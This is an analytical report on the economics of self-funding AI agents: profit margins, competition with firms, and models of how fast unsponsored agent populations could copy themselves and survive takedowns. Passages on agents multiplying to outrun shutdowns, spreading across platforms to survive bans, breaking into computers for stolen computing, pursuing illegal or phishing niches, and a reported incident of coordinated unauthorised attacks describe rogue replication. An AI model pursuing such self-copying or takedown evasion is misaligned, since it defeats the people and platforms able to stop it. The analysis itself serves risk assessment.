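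The table assumes that the computing for one translation costs $5 no matter how many agents want it. If the available processors could handle only 1,000 translations a day, new agents could not add to the supply of translations, so they would bid up the price of computing until it reached $50 per translation. The agents would still make nothing, but the $45 difference would go to the owners of the processors rather than to customers. The rise in processor rents during 2026 is consistent with some such bidding, although demand for training also pushes up rents.

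Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, observed undercutting in a simulated freelance market where language models bid for work. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, bids kept falling and agents spent less time on training. In a comparison of eight models, GPT-OSS-120B won jobs at an average of 55 percent of the client's budget and GPT-5 at 74 percent. GPT-OSS earned only 3 percent more than GPT-5 in total. If their jobs were of similar size, it did about 39 percent more jobs to earn that, which would be a poor trade for an agent that pays for its own computing. The simulation rewarded agents for the fees they won and charged nothing for computing, so it cannot show whether prices would stop falling when they reached the cost of running an agent.

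### Wages when workers can be copied

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson applied the same reasoning to uploads, simulations of individual human brains that anyone with the hardware could copy. His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to be copied if the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. A lender can pay for the copy's hardware and be repaid from its wages. Copying continues until contract lawyers earn little more than the lowest wage that any such upload will accept. A few willing uploads are enough to push wages down this far, unless they can agree among themselves to keep wages high.

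Hanson's uploads have human preferences, so they could refuse to work below some minimum wage that is still higher than the cost of their hardware. He expects selection to lower this minimum, because lenders would favour uploads willing to work hard for little pay. An AI agent has no such minimum unless its operator sets one.

In the mailing-list message *Re: No AI for Nano*, Hanson (2000) accepts that the price of copyable labour falls to the cost of hardware and energy "once there is enough competitive entry". The first successful entrant can make a profit if others find it hard to copy. But the prospect of that profit attracts many attempts, and on average the losses from failed attempts cancel it out.

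A formal version appears in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which assumes that investors build intelligent machines until one more would earn only the normal rate of interest. A machine's yearly wage is then

(interest rate + yearly rate at which machine prices fall) × price of a machine

If a machine costs $10,000, interest is 10 percent and machine prices halve every two years, the wage is about $4,500 a year, or 51 cents an hour, which is just enough to repay the machine's buyer. Two years later, a new machine costs $5,000 and the wage is about 25 cents an hour. The model leaves out wear and tear, which would raise both wages a little.

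Human wages fall just as fast in this model, unless people place a special value on services from other people. But people who own a share of the machines could still become richer. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib, restates Hanson's view as one in which humans live well above subsistence while machines "will only earn their subsistence".

Most later work concerns human wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks and assume that capital and labour are equally productive in any task that machines can do. Once machines can do every task, a worker can earn no more than the capital that could replace them, and wages collapse. Wages can keep rising if enough tasks remain too complex to automate, or if society reserves enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. The machines in this model are capital, and their earnings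 go to their owners. Korinek and Suh add that computing may earn very high returns until investors have built enough of it.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from two premises: computers can eventually do all valuable work at some finite cost, and the amount of computing grows without limit. The highest wage an employer will pay is then

value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

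If an hour of someone's work could be done with $5 of computing, that person can earn at most $5 an hour. Restrepo still expects average wages to be higher than before, although labour's share of total income falls towards zero as most income goes to the owners of computing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) replies that people could keep a positive share of income if physical work needs far more computing than mental work.

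Hanson and Restrepo both tie wages to the cost of computing. In Hanson's model that cost keeps falling with the price of computers, while in Restrepo's it settles at a constant value because each extra unit of computing adds the same amount of output. The difference matters a great deal to a person, who can spend the wage on food, but an agent only breaks even in either model because it owes its whole wage to whoever supplied the computing.

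Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats machines as earners that sell labour and buy what they need to maintain or multiply themselves. They could accumulate resources by starting with some, or by being more productive or more patient than people. The slides show that an economy of machines alone is possible in theory, but they do not estimate what an agent would earn. Higher productivity would bring an agent a profit only until its rivals matched it.

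The models described so far don't specify who supplies the jobs. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, assumes that someone has to turn a vague need into a task an agent can attempt, by specifying it, supplying data, arranging for someone to verify the result and making it safe to pay for. Suppose an agent creates $50 of value per task on average. If a task costs $20 to prepare, firms keep preparing more until computing is scarce, and the owners of the computing earn the other $30. If preparation costs $50 or more, nobody prepares new tasks. Agents then compete for the existing ones, the owners of idle computing earn nothing, and the owners of the tasks take the whole $50. A freelance platform that charges for bids collects part of that money, as in the earlier example of an agent that spends nearly all its income on bidding.

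### What could protect an agent's profit

An agent can keep a profit if it has something its rivals cannot copy or buy. The table lists six possible advantages of this kind, along with an assessment of whether an agent without a sponsor could have each one.

| Asset | Could the agent hold it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer relations | Yes | The agent has to find customers first |
| Private data | Yes | Often useful for only a few customers |
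| Reputation | Partly | Blockchain ratings are cheap to fake or destroy |
| Capital | Only what it earns or receives | Larger investors spread the same costs over more money |
| Speed | Not for long | Rivals can rent the same hardware |
| Legal standing | No | A person or firm has to provide it |

Customer relationships look like the most promising source of profit. Suppose it would take a regular customer $3 worth of time to try out another seller. The agent can then charge $8 for a job that costs it $5. If the customer orders ten jobs, the relationship is worth $30. But other agents will spend up to $30 on discounts or advertising to win a customer like that. So an agent that starts today can expect to make nothing overall, even though agents with established customers make a profit.

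Private data works in a similar way. An agent that has translated a company's manuals for a year knows which terms the company prefers, and a new rival does not. But if the agent copies itself, the copy has the same knowledge and can compete for the same customer. Hanson suggests that families of copies might agree to limit their numbers to keep prices up. A reader at Overcoming Bias objects that one copy willing to work for less would break the agreement.

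Reputation can protect a few sellers very well. In one test by Chiu and colleagues, 100 simulated agents acted at random, and the best-rated ones could take on several jobs at once. When the market had only one type of work, a single agent could dominate it. With 64 types of work, each with its own ratings, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.24 (0 means every agent gets the same share, and 1 means one agent gets everything). A new agent would therefore do better in a specialised line of work than in a general one.

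Human freelancers who had earned more in the past lost more of their income in the months after the first generative AI tools appeared. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* reports a study by Xiang Hui and colleagues in which monthly income fell by an additional 1.7 percent for every 1 percent more that a freelancer had previously earned. A record of good work may be worth less once customers can get acceptable work without hiring anyone.

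### Firms that run the same models

Free entry pushes the price down to the cost of the cheapest suppliers, and an agent without a sponsor is unlikely to be one of them. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an online post, gives about a 35 percent chance that something like a flood of agents able to cover their own computing costs will appear in the next few years. A commenter on the post objects that firms can run the same model with cheaper computing and existing business contacts. A firm could then add another worker for less than the independent agent must earn to keep running.

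The ledger below shows the effect on one job. The firm gets a 20 percent bulk discount on $5 of computing, and the market price just covers the firm's costs. The independent agent's customers want the discount described earlier of 10 percent of the price plus $1 for checking the seller. Both sellers pay the standard card fee. The bulk discount and the cost of access are assumptions.

| Line | Firm | Agent without a sponsor |
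|---|---|---|
| Market price | $4.43 | $4.43 |
| Customer's discount | – | −$1.44 |
| Card fee | −$0.43 | −$0.39 |
| Computing | −$4.00 | −$5.00 |
| Access to an account | – | −$0.50 |
| **Result** | **$0.00** | **−$2.90** |

The agent needs a market price of $7.75 to break even, 75 percent more than the firm does. Even if the agent accepted no profit and the firm's owners demanded a 10 percent return, the price the firm needs would rise by less than 50 cents.

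The agent fares better in work that a program can check and customers pay for in stablecoins, because it avoids the discount, the card fee and the cost of access. A firm could accept stablecoins too, which would lower the price to $4 and leave the agent losing $1 a job. That loss equals the firm's bulk discount, which could be smaller with an open-weight model because many hosts compete to run one.

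Firms also have costs that the ledger omits, such as staff. If these came to more than about $3.20 a job, the price would rise enough for the agent to break even. Suppose a firm spends $500 of staff time to enter a niche, such as translating the rules of old board games. It needs about 155 jobs to bring that cost down to $3.20 a job, so it may ignore a niche that offers only 50. An independent agent could serve that niche if it could find the work cheaply. This opportunity is likely to shrink as firms use their own agents to find and set up small lines of work.

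Illegal work might also suit an independent agent better. A firm with property and a bank account has more to lose from fraud, and an agent's lack of legal standing matters less where no seller can use the courts. The commenter who made the objection about firms doubts that this would help, because criminal cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would have the same advantages over the agent as firms do, though on a smaller scale. Another commenter suggests that a well-meaning operator could take all the easy legal opportunities before harmful agents did, though the illegal ones would remain. The open-access argument about phishing also applies, since newcomers would compete for the same victims.

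The firms' advantage therefore matters most in large, ordinary markets, where they can spread their overheads over many jobs. A self-funding agent would have to find work in small or illegal niches, which can support far fewer agents.

### Prices in work already exposed to AI

If competition from AI is lowering prices, the effect should appear first in translation, writing and simple coding. Most of the evidence covers the number of jobs, with little on prices. *Who Is AI Replacing?* found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for easily automated writing and coding jobs fell 21 percent compared with jobs that need manual skills. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* reports that Upwork postings for web and mobile development fell 13 percent in 2025. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala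 and colleagues, 2026) found that over two years, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall.

The available figures show much smaller drops in pay than a fall from $50 to $5, which would be 90 percent. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in exposed occupations had 2 percent fewer contracts and 5 percent lower earnings, which implies that they earned about 3 percent less per contract. Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* reports that wages have fallen for translation, basic copywriting and simple graphic design, and that one group of highly exposed freelancers lost as much as 14 percent of their earnings.

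One reason for the difference is that people still do most of this work, and few of them can live on $5 a job, so some leave. Knowledge at Wharton reports that established freelancers on one platform submitted 51 to 62 percent fewer bids after ChatGPT appeared, while total contracts and earnings held steady. Having fewer bidders reduces the pressure on prices. Writing and translation may be an exception. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a study in which demand for this work fell faster than the number of freelancers, so competition increased.

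Average pay can also hide the largest price falls. Suppose clients buy 100 translations at $50 each, then start doing the 50 easiest ones themselves with AI for $1.50 each. The platform records half as many jobs, still at $50 each, but the average cost across all 100 translations has dropped to $25.75.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracked spending by thousands of companies that use the payments firm Ramp. According to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, freelance marketplaces' share of that spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while AI providers' share rose from zero to nearly 3 percent. Disaster Avoidance Experts' *AI Is 25 Times Cheaper* reports that the most exposed companies spent about 3 cents more on AI for each dollar less they spent on freelancers. At that ratio, a client would replace a $50 job with $1.50 of AI.

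The ratio probably overstates the saving. It leaves out the time employees now spend prompting the model and checking the result, and some companies may have stopped buying the work. The article's figure of 25 times cheaper would also mean 4 cents per dollar, not 3. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, the client would pay $15 for what used to cost $50. An agent selling the same job would have to compete with that $15, regardless of what freelancers still charge.

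Interviews suggest that clients who continue to hire people bargain prices down when AI speeds up the work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on conversations with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, concludes that once clients and workers use the same tools, clients base the price on the faster working time. A client who knows that a two-hour task now takes 20 minutes offers to pay for 20 minutes. The sample is small and the evidence is freelancers' accounts rather than payment records, but the same bargaining would apply to an agent whose customers can see what a model call costs.

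Larger projects have held their value better. Chin and colleagues found that fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52 percent higher than for other projects in the same category and month, although the AI-related projects contained only slightly more tasks. Clients posted these budgets and may have paid different amounts. Chin and colleagues suggest that clients may be paying partly for someone who can combine many skills and deliver a finished product. An agent that learned to do this could earn a good margin at first, but anyone who could run a copy of it could offer the same service.

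## How fast and how large a self-funding population could grow

Competition tends to remove an agent's profit, but agents can multiply until it does. An agent with money to spare can pay for a copy of itself, as Conway Research designed Automaton to do, and the copy can then earn money for further copies. If the whole surplus goes into copies, the population grows each day by

growth rate = daily surplus ÷ cost of a copy − takedown rate

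The surplus is one agent's daily income minus its operating cost. The cost of a copy includes everything needed to launch it and get it earning. The takedown rate is the share of running agents that hosts, platforms or authorities stop each day.

### How long a population takes to double

The figures in this example are all assumptions. An agent costs $1 an hour to run, or $24 a day, and earns $36 a day, leaving a surplus of $12. Making a copy costs $1,000. About $300 of this is a reserve that keeps the copy's risk of running out of money at 5 percent if the payments it receives average $50. Another $240 covers ten days of operation before the first sale, and the remaining $460 pays for set-up and access to accounts.

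With no takedowns, the population grows 1.2 percent a day and doubles in about 58 days. If takedowns remove 1 percent of agents each day, growth falls to 0.2 percent a day and doubling takes about 347 days.

| Takedown rate per day | Growth per day | Time to double | Time to grow from 10 agents to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 58 days | 1.1 years |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 99 days | 1.8 years |
| 1% | 0.2% | 347 days | 6.3 years |
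| 1.2% | 0 | never | never |
| 2% | −0.8% | halves in 86 days | never |

According to Qu and colleagues, a population persists only if new copies start faster than copies can be stopped. In this example, the agents earn enough to add 1.2 percent to their number each day, so the population shrinks if the takedown rate is any higher. At a takedown rate of 1 percent a day, an agent runs for 100 days on average and needs 83 days to earn the price of a copy, so it pays for an average of 1.2 copies in its lifetime.

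A new copy helps a population grow only if it can earn money too. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count a new system as part of a population only when it can help add more systems. If one copy in five never makes a sale and soon stops running, the effective rate of copying falls from 1.2 to 0.96 percent a day, and a population that loses 1 percent a day to takedowns shrinks.

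### Who holds the savings

The growth equation treats the agents' savings as one fund, so 84 agents can together buy about one copy a day. Qu and colleagues describe this shared wallet and two alternatives. In both alternatives, each copy keeps its own wallet, and in one it also pays part of its surplus to the developer.

Separate wallets slow growth, because each agent has to save the full $1,000 alone. Without takedowns, the population doubles in 83 days instead of 58. With a 1 percent takedown rate, only 43 percent of agents last 83 days, and the rest lose their savings. The average agent then pays for only 0.76 copies, so the population shrinks. It can grow only if the takedown rate is below about 0.83 percent.

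A shared wallet avoids this loss, but anyone who controls or steals it can stop the whole population from buying copies. Qu and colleagues expect the first arrangements to be ones that pay the developer. At a 1 percent takedown rate, a developer who took one-sixth of the surplus from a shared fund would end growth.

### How many agents the income can support

The number of agents that can keep running is limited by the income open to them:

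carrying capacity = yearly income open to agents ÷ yearly cost of one agent

Running an agent continuously costs $43,800 a year at $5 an hour and $8,760 at $1 an hour. The first two rows of the table use the limits that Ling and colleagues found for independent x402 trade, converted to yearly amounts. The other two pools are assumptions.

| Yearly income open to agents | Agents at $5 an hour | Agents at $1 an hour |
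|---|---|---|
| $245,000 | 6 | 28 |
| $26 million | 600 | 3,000 |
| $100 million | 2,300 | 11,400 |
| $1 billion | 22,800 | 114,000 |

A pool of $100 million is large compared with the freelance market described earlier. Upwork's roughly 2.2 million projects in 2025 would be worth $440 million if each paid $200, the median in the Remote Labor Index, or $1.3 billion if each paid the index's average of $600. Agents would need to win between 8 and 23 percent of that market, after fees and discounts.

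*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario about AI systems that copy themselves without human control, describes much larger populations of about 100,000 agents in November 2026 and about 1 million by early 2027. At $1 an hour per agent, running them continuously would cost $876 million a year at the first size and $8.8 billion at the second. Customers would not have to cover all of this, because in the story some of the money comes from states, crime and the people who launched the agents.

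The scenario's growth rate is less extreme than its totals. Growing tenfold between November and April takes about 1.5 percent a day, not much more than in the example above. One commenter argues that the scenario's later models need too much hardware for there to be more than a few million of them.

### Growth that slows as agents multiply

The growth equation assumes that the thousandth agent earns as much as the first. In practice the first agents would take the best-paid work, and later ones would have to compete for the rest. The simplest way to include this is a logistic curve, in which the surplus falls steadily as the population grows and reaches zero at the carrying capacity:

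growth rate = (first agents' surplus ÷ cost of a copy) × (1 − N ÷ M) − takedown rate

Here N is the number of agents and M is the carrying capacity. The table starts with ten agents and uses the $100 million pool and an operating cost of $1 an hour.

| Takedown rate per day | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 9,700 | 11,400 | 11,400 |
| 0.5% | 130 | 1,300 | 5,100 | 6,700 |
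| 1% | 21 | 42 | 86 | 1,900 |

At a 1 percent takedown rate, the population settles at a sixth of the carrying capacity. Each agent still has a surplus of $10 a day, but all of it goes to replacing agents that have been stopped.

The result depends heavily on how quickly income falls. If agents instead each earn the full $36 a day until the pool is used up, and then share it equally, the pool supports about 8,100 agents rather than 1,900. This assumes a 1 percent takedown rate, at which replacements add $10 a day to the $24 cost of running an agent. Nobody has measured which assumption about income is closer to the truth.

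Hu and Rong describe a small real example of slowing growth in Spore.fun, where agents paid for copies by selling meme coins. The original agent produced two offspring, and the next three generations produced six, four and one in total. The average per agent rose from two to three, then fell to 0.67 and 0.25. Demand for meme coins was changing over the same months, so crowding may not have caused the decline.

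### Whether thin margins keep numbers small

*The Agentic Clusterfuck* argues that if agents earned even a modest average profit, people would have a strong incentive to launch huge numbers of them. One reader hopes that profit margins would shrink quickly if everyone did this. Another expects the population to level off as agents deprive each other of resources.

Thin margins slow growth without lowering the carrying capacity. If the first agents' surplus were $1.20 a day instead of $12, the population would take 578 days to double instead of 58, but the $100 million pool could still support 11,400 agents.

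However, a population with thin margins is much easier to stop. With a surplus of $1.20, growth ends once the takedown rate reaches 0.12 percent a day, or about one agent in 28 each month. A 5 percent rise in operating cost would also eliminate the surplus. Thin margins limit the population's size when losses are frequent or costs are unstable, and otherwise mainly delay growth.

Outside money can remove the delay of waiting for existing agents to save up. An investor with $10 million could launch 10,000 copies at once, at $1,000 each. To earn 10 percent a year, the investor would need a surplus of only 27 cents a day from each copy, plus $1 a day for every 0.1 percent of copies taken down daily.

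Some people might pay for agents that lose money. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* gives the example of governments and terrorist groups that want agents to spread disinformation or attack computers. These agents would not be self-funding, but their income would reduce the subsidy they need. If each agent lost $2 a day, $1 million a year would keep about 1,370 running, compared with 114 if they earned nothing.

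### Cheaper computing and a changing pool

If the cost of running an agent fell from $1 to 50 cents an hour, a $100 million pool could support 22,800 agents instead of 11,400. If the pool also halved because customers paid less, the number of agents would stay at 11,400. If the pool fell by three-quarters, the number would drop to 5,700.

Recent spending figures suggest that customers keep some of the savings. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), a Greek report on an Axios analysis, finds that token prices fell and AI use rose steeply during 2026, but growth in spending slowed sharply. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Axios that the companies that use AI most were slowing their spending fastest. These figures cover what companies pay for AI, not what they would pay independent agents, and slower growth doesn't mean that total spending fell.

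Hardware prices can also rise. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, renting an Nvidia B300 processor cost $4.55 an hour in late 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 in late November. If every agent rented one and had no other costs, a $100 million pool would have supported about 2,500 agents for a year at the first price, 1,480 at the second and 1,590 at the third.

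A shortage of computing could slow growth further. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* cites a forecast that memory chips will stay scarce through 2027, and says small buyers have less bargaining power than large technology companies. But the market loosened in November, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports that 59 percent of the people at one trading event for processor contracts were sellers and 23 percent were buyers. One executive said multi-year rents for some advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks.

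A population of 11,400 agents would be too small to run into a worldwide shortage of processors. On the earlier assumptions, a busy server with eight H100 processors can serve about 120 agents, so the population would need about 760 H100s. At the transaction price EconoTimes reported, renting them would cost about $18 million a year. One million agents would need about 67,000 H100s, and buying that much capacity could push up the price.

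### A ban that stops every copy

The takedown rate is based on the assumption that agents stop one at a time, but copies that use the same model, host or payment service can all fail on the same day. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models such shared failures and measures long-run growth by the average logarithm of the growth factor. An ordinary average is misleading because growth compounds. A population that grows 50 percent one month and shrinks 50 percent the next has an average change of zero but ends up 25 percent smaller.

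Suppose that each month a platform has a 5 percent chance of banning the agents. The table compares average monthly growth with the growth rate of a typical population over many months.

| Share of agents lost in a ban | Average, at 1.2% a day | Typical, at 1.2% a day | Average, at 0.2% a day | Typical, at 0.2% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 38% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% | 1.4% | −5.4% |
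| 99% | 36% | 14% | 0.9% | −16% |
| 100% | 36% | dies out | 0.9% | dies out |

With growth of 0.2 percent a day and bans that each remove 90 percent of agents, the average population size grows, but a typical population shrinks. The few populations that avoid every ban pull up the average. If a ban removes every agent, the population eventually dies out, however fast it grew before the ban.

Agents could protect themselves from bans by using several platforms. Suppose a platform has a 5 percent chance of banning them each month. Agents that used a single platform would be banned from it once every 20 months on average. If they always kept half their number on each of two platforms, and the bans were independent, they would be banned from both in the same month once every 400 months on average. Using two platforms would offer less protection if all the agents relied on one model or payment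 service.

Agents can also recover if somebody restarts them. In Lo and Zhao's model, a group of AI systems that cannot restore itself and gets no human help disappears at the first shared failure. A sponsor could restart the agents, but the population would then depend on a sponsor again.

### Unequal agents and one large payment

Average surplus can understate growth if some agents are better than others and their copies inherit the advantage. Suppose 50 agents each have a surplus of $24 a day and another 50 only break even. If all 100 instead had the average surplus of $12, they would grow to about 860 in 180 days without takedowns. If the profitable agents' copies were equally profitable, the total would be about 3,600. If the difference between agents were due to luck, 860 would be the better estimate.

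A large one-off payment raises the number of agents without changing their growth rate. The $50,000 that Truth Terminal received would pay for 50 copies at $1,000 each. A population that starts with one agent and grows 1.2 percent a day takes about 328 days to reach 50. If takedowns removed 2 percent of the agents each day, the 50 agents would shrink to one in about 16 months.

### Copies that run on stolen computing

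An agent that steals computing doesn't need a surplus to copy itself. In the simpler of two models by Crawley and Tanaka, each agent tries to break into computers that can run more agents. Over the time one attempt takes, the population grows by

copies added per success × chance of success − share of agents lost

If a successful attempt adds two agents on average and 20 percent of agents are lost per attempt period, the population grows when more than one attempt in ten succeeds. Its limit is set by how many computers the agents can break into and how quickly the owners cut off access. The carrying capacity above does not apply because this growth does not depend on customers' spending.

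The other model lets agents work together, which makes a large population better at breaking in than a small one. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, and it can create a minimum size below which a population shrinks. In one example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time but would need a 20 percent success rate to grow. At one assumed level of benefit from cooperation, the population grows only if it starts with more than about 463 agents. Doubling that benefit lowers the threshold to 86.

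Crawley and Tanaka call this a "toy theory" and do not claim that any current population is near the threshold. The OpenAI data they cite on cooperation in cybersecurity tasks covers groups of up to 16 agents. Much larger groups of OpenAI agents coordinated unauthorised attacks during the Hugging Face incident in 2026, but they ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the incident does not show that stolen computing power can sustain a population.

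A population of agents that earn more than they cost to run can also need a minimum size to grow. If the population had to pay someone $100 a day to manage its accounts, each agent's daily surplus would be $12 minus an equal share of that $100. With a 1 percent takedown rate, each agent needs a surplus of $10 to pay for replacements, so the population would have to start with more than 50 agents.

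Larger populations can also be easier to find. Crawley and Tanaka suggest extending their model so that losses rise with the number of agents. If the daily takedown rate in the logistic example started at zero and rose by 0.1 percentage points for every 1,000 agents, the population would settle at about 5,900 instead of 11,400.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table uses the logistic example with a takedown rate of 0.5 percent a day as its baseline. Each row makes one input 25 percent worse and leaves the others unchanged.

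| Input made 25% worse | Time to double at first | Population settles at | Evidence for the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 days | 6,700 | – |
| Income open to all agents | 99 days | 5,000 | Mostly a guess |
| Takedown rate | 121 days | 5,500 | A guess |
| Cost of a copy | 151 days | 5,500 | A guess |
| Operating cost | 693 days | 1,500 | Published prices and bills from trials |
| Income of each early agent | shrinks | 0 | A few trials, most with little or no revenue |

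Operating cost and income per agent matter most because the surplus is the difference between them. If an agent costs $24 a day to run, a 25 percent fall in income, from $36 to $27 a day, cuts the surplus by 75 percent, from $12 to $3. An otherwise acceptable error in estimating either figure can therefore change whether the population is predicted to grow at all.

If agents can earn more than they cost to run, the total income available to them is the largest source of uncertainty about how many could keep running. Plausible operating costs range from about $1 to $15 an hour, a factor of 15. By comparison, the upper limit for independent x402 trade is more than 100 times the lower limit, and such trade is only one possible source of income.

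The takedown rate is also very uncertain. Bottleneck Labs stopped one of its seven online agents because of complaints, during a trial totaling at most 21 agent-days. That suggests a rate of about 5 percent a day, but with only one case, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 27 percent. The example population would shrink over most of that range. However, the agent had sent unwanted invoices, and its own sponsor stopped it, so the rate could be much lower for agents that attract fewer complaints.
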